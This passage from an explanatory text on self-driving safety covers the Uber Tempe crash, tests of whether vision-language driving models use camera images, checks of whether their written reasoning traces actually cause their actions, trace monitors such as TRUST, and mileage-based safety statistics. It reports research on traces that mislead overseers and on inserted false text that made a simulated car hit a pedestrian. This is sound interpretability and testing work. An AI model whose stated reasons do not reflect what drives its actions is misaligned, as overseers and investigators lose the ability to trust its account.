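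When the second ended, the car still could not avoid a collision without exceeding its braking limit. In that case, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, and not to brake hard only to reduce the impact. The car hit her at 63 km/h. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the emergency began would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h, if the brakes had reached that force immediately. The system's separate limit on how quickly braking could increase would also have prevented such an immediate response.

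The operator was the last protection. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin a response that could have prevented the crash.

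The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and said Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a failure to address the complacency that automation produces. The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Bainbridge thought people could not sustain that kind of quiet monitoring. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely reviewed the video. Investigators also listed as contributing factors the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

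Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during self-driving, partly because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, staged the crossing on a closed course with a motorised dummy and a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

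Someone could have run that closed-course test on Uber's software before the crash, because the hazard was already known. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included such encounters. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The software would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that measured only whether it had detected something at the woman's position. Counting how often its label for her changed, or checking its prediction of her path two seconds ahead, would have exposed the fault.

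After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In the company's simulation of it, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. This is weaker evidence than an outside test because the engineers were testing only the case they had just studied.

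### Whether a model uses the picture

In Tempe, investigators could read the labels that the perception software passed to the planner. Engineers build many vision-language-action models around a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and answers in text. This kind of model produces no such list of labels, so researchers often test its perception by asking it questions about a scene. But it can often answer correctly without using the image. For example, "yes" is a safe answer to "Should the driver slow down?" in most driving tests.

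The simplest check is to remove the image and see whether the system's answers change. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, gave 12 models driving questions with clean images, with 15 kinds of degraded image, and with black frames. On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 59.0 per cent correctly with the images and 59.5 per cent with black frames, where random guessing would score about 33. The questions often included strong clues, such as which camera had seen the object and where it was in the frame. Most models' accuracy also barely changed when the images were degraded, while people's fell sharply. The black-frame results suggest that the models' accuracy held steady because they relied little on the images, not because they could interpret degraded ones well.

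The models did not all behave this way. The largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0 to 23.5 per cent without the images, so the picture did affect its answers. All twelve models are now old, but newer ones have a version of the same problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about missing images. On average, the models confidently described the nonexistent pictures more than 60 per cent of the time. Without images, four leading models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on six general and medical tests.

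That ratio somewhat overstates the problem, because guessing also earns marks. If a model scores 60 per cent on a four-choice test, random answers would "keep" 42 per cent of its accuracy. In a more striking result that does not depend on the ratio, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test, and it beat both the leading image models and radiologists on questions it had not seen. They also found that GPT-5.1 did worse when told the image was missing and asked to guess, so testers who use that instruction to find questions answerable from the text alone will overlook some of them.

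Blurring an image shows more about what a model uses than removing it does. In *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), which tests driving knowledge specific to different regions, three stronger models lost 11 to 17 percentage points without the image but only 1 to 4 when it was blurred. They were apparently using the broad layout of the scene and little of the detail. A weaker model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, scored about the same in every condition. A model that relies on broad layout may recognise a junction but miss a small detail such as the stop arm on a school bus.

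Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, tested models by changing the scene. They asked six small open models 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images, and used a program to derive the correct answers from existing labels. For the weather test, they made foggy, rainy and snowy versions of 24 clear daytime scenes. The models changed their answers in 13 to 39 per cent of the pairs of original and altered scenes. A low figure is suspicious but does not prove a fault, since fog should not change the answer to every question. The measure also does not show whether a changed answer became right or wrong.

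Gangisetty and colleagues' breakdown of accuracy is stronger evidence. The models PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7 per cent on the weather questions. PaliGemma was about equally accurate whether the right answer was yes or no. SmolVLM got 86 per cent of the "no" questions right but only 44 per cent of the "yes" questions, because it tended to answer no whatever the picture contained. SmolVLM is much more dangerous if the question is whether there is a hazard ahead. At junctions, Qwen2.5-VL scored 79 per cent overall but 57 per cent on hazards. All six models did better at night than on clear days, which the researchers attribute to questions such as whether to use headlights, where a habit of saying yes happens to be right after dark.

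Even if a model's answers with and without the image match perfectly, it may use the image when it has one and guess the same answer when it does not. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats such a match as a proxy, because the output alone cannot show whether the model relied on the image. A better test changes only the detail that should reverse the answer, as in the paired runs with the bus's signals on and off. A model that ignores the signals will get one of each pair wrong.

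Question tests also measure answers rather than driving, so a model can pass them and still have a use gap.

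## Testing whether its stated reasons produce its actions

A model that writes a reasoning trace before it moves seems to offer a way to close that gap, because an overseer can read what the model detected and what it will do about it. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning *functional* if writing it improves the driving, and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the action. An overseer who reads "slowing for the school bus" naturally assumes that the trace is faithful and that the bus caused the braking. But writing a trace could improve the driving simply by giving the network more computation before it commits to a path, whatever the words mean. An investigator who reads the trace to find out why the car moved needs it to be faithful, while an engineer who only wants fewer collisions does not.

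### Five checks on a fallen tree

Suppose a tree has fallen across the car's lane, the next lane is clear, and a broken line permits the car to cross into it. The fixed order in which Foutter and colleagues' driving models write their reasoning forms a chain:

camera images → scene description → justification → named manoeuvre → path

In their strictest definition of a faithful model, each stage depends only on the stage before it. If o stands for the images, z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the three written stages, and a for the path, then

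P(z₁, z₂, z₃, a | o) = P(z₁ | o) × P(z₂ | z₁) × P(z₃ | z₂) × P(a | z₃)

The images can then affect the path only through the text, whereas in the actual models the last factor is P(a | z₁, z₂, z₃, o). A car that met the strict definition would lack information it needs to steer, since the words "lane change left" do not give the distance to the tree. But Foutter and colleagues use the definition to derive five checks that an inspector can apply to a finished trace.

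| The inspector compares | A failure at the fallen tree |
|---|---|
| Images and scene description | The description has a parked lorry where the tree is |
| Scene description and justification | The description has a clear road, but the justification is a blocked lane |
| Justification and manoeuvre | The model writes that it must go around the tree, then names "lane keeping" |
| Manoeuvre and path | The model names "lane change left", but the path runs straight on |
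| Justification and path | The model writes that it will slow down first, but the path changes lanes at full speed |

The last check is included because a manoeuvre's name leaves out details. A path can match "lane change left" but lack the slowing described in the justification.

A trace passes only if it passes all five checks. Foutter and colleagues prove that a model that meets their definition will always pass if the checks make no mistakes. But a model can also pass without meeting the definition. Suppose the model has learned to copy the car in front, which swerves around the tree. The model describes the tree correctly, says it will change lanes because of the tree, and does so. It passes every check even though the tree had no effect on its path, and it may drive into the tree when there is no car in front.

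### Training a model to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues first tested whether a model that drives better also reasons better. They compared two versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo driving model. The first was trained to imitate annotated examples, and the second had the same training followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and learns to favor those that score higher. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. The researchers then checked which version had planned the more accurate path.

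The second version's steering improved most reliably where its explanation was also better. But it often improved where both explanations were wrong about the scene, and even where the annotator preferred the older version's explanation. Its speed control improved about equally whether or not the explanations matched the scene, as long as the two explanations were similar. The 200 scenes were divided among six categories, so some categories are small, and this kind of comparison cannot show what caused any particular path. It does show that engineers can't take a better driving score as evidence of better reasoning.

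The researchers therefore trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to apply the five checks, and used its verdicts in the driving model's reward. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 40,000 traces to train Pinocchio, many of them with deliberate inconsistencies. On a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check. The driving model's reward combined path accuracy, correct formatting, and the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities Pinocchio assigned to passing each check. Because of the logarithms, a very low probability on one check sharply reduces the reward. Five probabilities of 0.9 give a sum of −0.53, but if one of them falls to 0.01, the sum drops to −5.03.

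The next table gives results on about 20,000 held-out scenes from Germany. All the models started from the same imitation-trained version. Path error is the average distance from the path a human driver took.

| Reward during further training | Traces passing all five checks | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Path accuracy only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Similarity to expert reasoning and path, scored by a general model | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
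| Path accuracy, format and Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio's reward raised consistency by 18 percentage points compared with training on path accuracy alone, and by 4 points compared with the stronger rival, but nearly two in five traces still failed. The rival did better on the two checks that involve the scene, while Pinocchio did better on the two that involve the path. Gemini supplied both Pinocchio's training labels and the final scores, so the model may partly have learned to match Gemini's judgments. The second check is also flawed because Gemini was instructed to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the scene description, so its labels do not test the link between the written description and the justification.

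In the more demanding test, the researchers had Gemini add one hazard to each of 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then judged whether the model's text and path both reacted sensibly and for the same reason. The Pinocchio-trained model succeeded in five scenes (7.6 per cent) and Alpamayo-1.5 in three (4.6 per cent), which the paper presents as a 1.6-fold improvement. The two other models also succeeded in three. A difference of two scenes could easily be chance, and the clearer result is that every model failed in more than 90 per cent of scenes. Foutter and colleagues treat the figures as a directional signal, since none of the models had trained on AI-generated images.

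### Changing one thing at a time

The tests with painted hazards checked whether adding a cause produced a response. An auditor can also start from an explanation the model has already given and change the things mentioned in it. In the fallen-tree example, the auditor can try three changes, each with a control that shows whether the editing itself disturbed the model. The invented figures below show how far left the planned path ends.

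| Change | What the explanation implies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None, repeated 20 times | Moves left | 3.4 to 3.6 m, average 3.5 |
| Erase the tree and its shadow | Keeps its lane | 0.1 m |
| Control: erase a roadside bush | Still moves left | 3.5 m |
| New instruction: turn right before the tree | Turns right | Turns right |
| Control: reword the original instruction, same meaning | Still moves left | 3.5 m |
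| Overwrite the reasoning: "tree is on the verge, keep lane" | Keeps its lane | 3.3 m |
| Control: reword the reasoning, same meaning | Still moves left | 3.4 m |

The auditor judges the overwritten reasoning by how much more it moves the path than harmless rewording does:

effect of meaning = distance(path after edit, original path) − distance(path after rewording, original path)

Here that is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 metres, almost nothing in a 3.5-metre lane change. The tree causes the manoeuvre, as the model wrote, but the written words do not. An overseer can therefore use the trace to learn why the car moved, at least in this scene, but can't use it to prevent accidents by correcting the model's reasoning before it acts, because the corrections would have almost no effect.

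If the car had still moved left after the tree was gone, the explanation would have been false. The auditor would then look for the real cause, perhaps by erasing the car in front. The auditor should run the overwriting test only in simulation or on planned paths, because a model that passes it will steer toward the tree.

### What these tests found in driving models

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, from the Korean institute KAIST, used the rewording control on four models. The team measured each effect as a percentage of the change in the model's path when its cameras went black. Reversing or replacing the stated decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 14 to 19 per cent. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, depend on having some text in place but hardly at all on its meaning. The same kinds of edits moved their paths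 by about 3 per cent on average, while deleting the text or filling it with dots moved them by about 16 per cent.

The KAIST team also erased the objects that three of the models had named as reasons, and checked the edited frames by hand for leftover traces, such as the glow of an erased car's tail lights. The new explanations consistently left out the erased object, which is good evidence that the models' descriptions depend on the image. The paths did not always match the new explanations, but the team gives only examples and does not report how often this happened.

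Alpamayo-1.5 ended up on the side it had named in fewer than half of the scenes, while AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202. This result needs more caution because bends in the road may account for some of the mismatches. The team determined the side from where the path ended relative to the car's starting direction, so on a road that bends right, a car that nudges left within its lane still ends up to the right. Alpamayo's explanations include many small nudges of this kind.

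Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber's autonomous-vehicle laboratory tested the models in a driving simulator for *VLADriveBench* (2026), and came to a more favourable view of Alpamayo and a worse one of ORION. They first fed each model its own text back through their editing tool, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments. ORION's stated intentions matched its actions in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario and distance. An auditor who only compared words with movements would have rated it the most faithful model in the study. But ORION's words and movements agree because both respond to the same images. One piece of its reasoning shortened its planned path by 0.44 metres on average, and when the researchers shuffled those words into nonsense, the path still shortened by 0.43 metres. Replacing the text with the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

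Alpamayo-1.5's driving matched its stated reasons less often, but changing those reasons affected its driving more. When the researchers inserted text describing a stopped car on a road that was actually empty, the model's car travelled 20 metres less than normal in six seconds. They then put an obstacle in the simulated road and inserted text claiming that the road was clear. When the obstacle was a pedestrian near the kerb, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, though it always stopped without the false text. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, the text had no effect. The text apparently overrides the visual evidence when that evidence is weak. Alpamayo was trained on real footage and not on this simulator, so Nguyen and colleagues consider these effect sizes an upper limit.

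*CausalDriveBench* (2026) seems to contradict them. On one scene, it replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with explanations that called for incompatible behaviours, and the path did not change. A single scene can't settle the matter, and the findings are compatible if the text has less influence when the picture clearly determines the action. In that case, an auditor who tests only such scenes would wrongly conclude that the text is harmless.

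### Finding causes that nobody named

Erasing the tree tests only the cause that the model named. If a robot's movement depends on a shadow on the wall, an auditor is unlikely to think of erasing it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, search the whole image instead. They divide the camera images into small patches, blur a random selection of them, and measure how much the robot's next action changes. They repeat this for 100 random selections and give a high Interventional Significance Score (ISS) to patches whose blurring tends to coincide with large changes.

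The formal definition compares the model's full range of possible actions with and without patch i:

ISS(i) = average over recordings of Σₜ D( π(action | Xₜ) ‖ π(action | Xₜ without patch i) )

Here Xₜ is the images and instruction at time t, π is the policy, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. It would take too long to compute this for every patch, so the practical version uses the squared distance between actions at one moment:

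ISS(i) ≈ (1 ÷ Nq) × Σₖ hᵢₖ × ‖aₖ − a‖²

N is the number of random selections, and q is the chance that a selection blurs a given patch. The term hᵢₖ is 1 if selection k blurs patch i and 0 otherwise. The original action is a, and aₖ is the action with selection k blurred.

The Nuisance Mass Ratio then measures how much of this influence comes from irrelevant parts of the picture. A person or the simulator marks which patches show the robot, the task objects and their supports. Everything else, such as walls, reflections and stray objects, counts as nuisance.

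Nuisance Mass Ratio = highest-scoring patches in nuisance regions ÷ all highest-scoring patches

If 14 of the 40 highest-scoring patches show the wall behind the table, the ratio is 0.35. A robot that attended only to its task would score close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio for a robot-arm policy called π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks, with 25 attempts at each task in each of five runs. The higher the ratio, the less often the robot succeeded, with a correlation of −0.77. That is strong, but they tried five ways of defining the "highest-scoring" group, and this was the best result. The policy had also trained on 18 of the 41 tasks, and familiarity could both raise success and lower the ratio. They also compared their scores with attention maps, which show the weights a network gives to different parts of an image and are often used to show what it "looks at". When they altered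 the irrelevant regions, changes in ISS tracked changes in the action more closely than changes in attention did, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 against 0.49 to 0.64. This comparison favors ISS, because ISS is itself computed from changes in the action.

The method takes about 5 seconds to analyse each moment, while the policy takes 0.08 seconds to choose an action, so the method suits audits rather than live monitoring. It can also mislead when two actions are equally good. If both lanes beside the fallen tree are clear, blurring an unimportant patch might make the car pass on the right instead of the left, and the patch would get a very high score.

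### Instructions and memorised movements

Robot arms provide the clearest cases of policies that ignore what they appear to respond to. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The objects are almost exactly where they were in training, so a robot can succeed by repeating a memorised movement.

In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues changed the test's objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models' success rates fell from above 90 per cent to zero in the hardest settings. Some models still made the grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and produced the same actions when the instruction was gibberish. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues report that modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting posture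 cut success from about 95 per cent to below 30.

Rewording the instruction barely affected most models in *LIBERO-Plus*, but a model that ignores instructions would do equally well. Further experiments indicated that the models were largely ignoring them. Asking for a different task in the same scene is a more informative test. For example, if a robot is told to put the bowl on the stove but still carries it to the plate, where it usually goes, the robot has not used the instruction.

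Adding written reasoning does not necessarily help. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model that writes a reasoning trace before each short series of movements. It succeeds nearly every time on the original LIBERO benchmark and 78.9 per cent of the time on a version of LIBERO-Plus with stray objects and altered textures and lighting. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with other text in 100 episodes and counted how often the robot completed its task.

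| Reasoning text supplied to the robot | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Corrected | 89% |
| Stated action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

With 100 episodes, these differences could be due to chance, but a robot that acted on its text should have failed constantly when the text was an instruction to let go. The text still had some effect, since removing it changed about a fifth of the gripper commands, though in no consistent direction.

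### Looking inside the network

All the tests so far treat the model as a closed box. A researcher with access to its internal values can also use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from them. To test whether the driving model registers that something is blocking its lane, she records the internal values h, a long list of numbers, in thousands of scenes with and without a blockage. She then finds weights w and a constant b so that

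P(lane blocked) = σ(w · h + b)

is high for the blocked scenes and low for the others, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe works on new scenes, the information is present in the network. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues, who used such probes to find the properties of objects and their spatial relations inside the robot model OpenVLA.

A successful probe shows that information about the blockage is present at that point in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose an action. The probe may also have learned to read something that accompanies blockages, such as brake lights ahead, so the researcher needs test scenes where one appears without the other. An unsuccessful probe is weak evidence that the information is missing, because the network may store it in a form that a linear formula can't read.

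*Steering* changes the internal values and watches the action. The researcher adds a multiple of some direction v, perhaps the probe's own weights, while the model runs:

new h = h + αv

If the car changes lanes on an open road when α is large, that direction can influence the path. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon and colleagues (2025) changed robots' behaviour in this way by strengthening internal features related to ideas such as speed. But a large α may put the network in a state it never reaches on its own, and the result would then reveal little about ordinary driving. The complementary experiment is to remove the direction from h when a tree blocks the lane. If the car then drives straight on, and removing a random direction of the same size has no such effect, that is good evidence that the car normally relies on that information.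 Engineers can also run probes continuously as alarms, which need to predict failures but not explain them.

### Whether to rely on the trace

Reasoning traces can help with oversight because they come before the movement and anyone can read them. If a model writes that it is holding a cup while its gripper is empty, a monitor can flag the error before the arm moves. Karnik and colleagues built such a monitor, called TRUST. It reads the trace as the model writes it, estimates how likely the finished trace is to be correct, and steers the choice of words when that likelihood is low. On Alpamayo-1.5, it raised the share of correct traces from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent, as judged by another AI model. In simulated driving on 300 difficult clips, the collision rate fell from 15.3 per cent (46 clips) to 10.7 per cent (32 clips).

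The researchers chose those clips because the uncorrected model strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path, so some improvement could be luck. But luck is a less likely explanation because a rival method that picked the best of four complete traces did not change the collision rate on the same clips. Over all 888 clips, the reduction was small and not statistically significant. The monitoring and steering also added about 81 per cent to the model's computing time.

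The case against relying on readable explanations is that they reassure people whether or not they are connected to the action. TRUST raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's claims about whether it was holding something from 69 to 90 per cent, but the robot's success rate over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9 to 78.3 per cent. A supervisor reading the corrected traces would have had good reason to trust the robot more, even though it was no better at its tasks. ORION can mislead people in a similar way because its text and actions agree so well. So can a logged trace, if an investigator reads it after a crash as a true account of why the system acted.

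One response is to train models so that their stated reasoning has more influence on their actions, which works to a degree. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted text affected Alpamayo-1.5 three to five times as much as an earlier version without the same reinforcement learning. But they also note that a mistaken sentence can then cause a crash, as it did with the pedestrian at the kerb. The design of the reward matters too. *CausalDriveBench* compared two driving models built on the same base and attributes a 9-point difference in their understanding of cause and effect to their rewards. Rewards that tied reasoning to familiar driving paths harmed this understanding the most.

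Another approach is to treat the trace as a commitment rather than an explanation. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines the problem as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions, and proposes checking candidate actions against the plan while the robot runs. A supervisor can then use the plan to predict what the robot will do, without assuming it explains why. But the plan itself can be wrong. In one of Karnik and colleagues' scenes, Alpamayo-1.5 should have planned to stop for a stop sign but instead planned to nudge left around a stopped vehicle that did not exist, so a car that followed the plan perfectly would have driven past the sign.

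## Verifying behaviour before release

Before release, a company also has to find out how the complete system behaves. It can test the system in chosen situations, count incidents over many miles of driving, or try to prove that certain failures can't occur.

### Scenarios, simulators and tracks

A scenario test puts the system in a defined situation and checks whether its behaviour meets a requirement. Engineers usually begin with a description in words, such as "the car approaches a stopped school bus". These descriptions come from the hazard analysis, police crash records and recordings of moments when a safety driver took over. Engineers then set a range for each relevant quantity, perhaps 20 to 50 km/h for the car's speed and 5 to 60 degrees for the sun's height above the horizon, and choose one value from each range to get a case they can run.

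Values picked at random mostly produce easy cases. Many teams therefore use a search program that runs a case, measures how close the car came to breaking the requirement, and picks values that should bring it closer next time. This method, *falsification*, finds faults quickly, but the failures it collects don't show how often the car would fail on the road. To estimate that, engineers weight each kind of case by how often it really occurs:

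overall failure rate = Σ (share of real encounters × failure rate in that kind of case)

Suppose the sun is low behind 2 per cent of stopped buses, and the car fails at 10 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of the rest. It then fails at about 0.3 per cent of all buses. If the sun is actually low behind 4 per cent of them, the failure rate is about 0.5 per cent, so an error in the traffic statistics matters as much as an error in the software test.

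Simulation lets engineers test a self-driving car in millions of cases without endangering anyone. Track tests use real brakes and sensors, with motorised dummies, but a crew can stage only a limited number of runs in a day. Supervised driving on public roads exposes the car to real traffic, but when the safety driver takes over, engineers have to simulate what the car would have done if she hadn't.

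The simplest simulator replays a recording of a real drive, with everyone else following the path they took originally. If the new software stops where the old software drove on, a recorded cyclist may ride into the back of the car because the recording can't react. A better simulator uses models of how people respond, but any errors in those models carry over into the test.

To check a simulator, engineers run the same cases on a track and compare the results, including some track runs that they did not use to tune the simulator. The spread of the results must match as well as the average. Suppose a car must stop at least 6 metres from a bus, and it stops 6.8 metres away on average both on the track and in simulation. The standard deviation is 0.4 metres on the track but 0.2 metres in simulation, where the tarmac is perfectly uniform. If both sets of distances follow a bell curve, the real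 car stops too close in about 2.3 per cent of approaches and the simulated car in about 0.003 per cent.

Companies also use simulation to compare their software with people. Waymo reports that it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But simulating crashes that people had can't reveal the ones that only software would cause.

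Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports another comparison, made after a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near her school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. The company said the car had braked from about 27 km/h to under 10, and that in its model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 23. That result depends on how the driver was modelled, and it assumes the driver would have approached at the same speed as the car. A careful person might have driven more slowly with children and a crossing guard nearby.

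### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If the true rate is λ deaths per mile and each mile is an independent test, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would occur only one time in twenty:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

The safety case's 300 successful trials, which were compatible with a failure rate of 1 per cent, were an instance of this rule.

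*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the rule of three to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the human rate has stayed between roughly 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, so the distance today would be about 215 to 270 million miles.

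The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. A single death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the distance to 435 million miles. Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than the average driver. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating a real improvement of 20 per cent, and 215 billion miles for an improvement of 5 per cent. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance needed. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can learn about them sooner. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate no higher than the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013.

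Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could prove safety by test driving before release. They calculated that a fleet of 100 cars would take 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) objects to the size of that fleet. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the same distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but driving 100,000 cars on public roads would no longer be a test before release.

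Waymo's driverless fleet had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the 2016 calculation. This does not complete the demonstration, because the calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a person died when a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. The human death rate includes crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong, so a fair comparison has to include this one. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths.

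### What a software update does to the count

The formula also assumes that the car and its use stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Jones quotes, accepts that this is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under the most favourable assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

On a strict reading, every update resets the count to zero. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the fleet added about 100 million in the next six months, or nearly 4 million a week. At that pace, a single release installed on every car would have to run unchanged for about 71 weeks without a death to meet Kalra and Paddock's first standard. For crashes with serious injuries, which human drivers in Waymo's areas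 have at a rate of 0.21 per million miles, it would need less than four weeks without one.

Restarting testing from zero after an update wastes earlier evidence, since most of the software usually stays the same. Conservative Bayesian methods let an assessor reuse some of that evidence. The assessor states a few beliefs about the system before and after the change, and the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the driving record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) presents a version for new software releases and new places of use.

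*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car moving from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 80 per cent sure that the chance of failure per scenario is below 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90 per cent sure that summer is no worse than winter. She wants to claim that the chance in summer is below 1 in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, her guaranteed confidence in that claim is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the previous winter raises it to about 89.9 per cent, an effect equivalent to roughly 120 summer scenarios. More winter driving hardly helps, because her starting beliefs limit how high it can raise her confidence.

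In the example, the weather changes but the software does not. Small changes to a neural network can alter its behaviour unexpectedly, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) judges it probably infeasible to use data from earlier versions to support reliability claims about machine-learning components. Successive miles may also not be independent tests, like successive frames showing the same bus. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accounts for this possible dependence in its statistics.

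### Waymo's record against human drivers

Fatal crashes are too rare to compare, but other crashes are common enough, and Waymo publishes this comparison for its 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas, the largest of which are Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
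| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The percentages imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,020. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo takes its own crash figures from the reports that American regulators require, and the human figures from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For both Waymo and human drivers, it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A typical police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of human crashes by the miles of all vehicles would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

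People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent go unreported and raises the human injury benchmark accordingly. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo would still have an advantage, but it would shrink from 82 to about 74 per cent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, checked the claim with a different method. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read 736 crash reports from several companies and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about 22 per cent. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers overall, and 81 per cent lower for crashes with injuries. The overall rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent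 lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers made their own judgements but relied on Waymo's mileage data and on crash reports that the companies wrote.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the shares of different crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that files reports. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless-car crashes as of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the other vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are necessarily equal. Waymo's own data fit this pattern, since about half of its injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, where its advantage over human drivers is 48 per cent,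 compared with 96 per cent at intersections.

Jang also found that about half of the driverless cars in his sample had no passengers to injure, which biases the comparison in their favour. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes he compared and in 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28 per cent to 44 per cent, which removes about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, inside or outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not a passenger is present. The airbag comparison shows an equal reduction, so empty cars can't explain most of the result.

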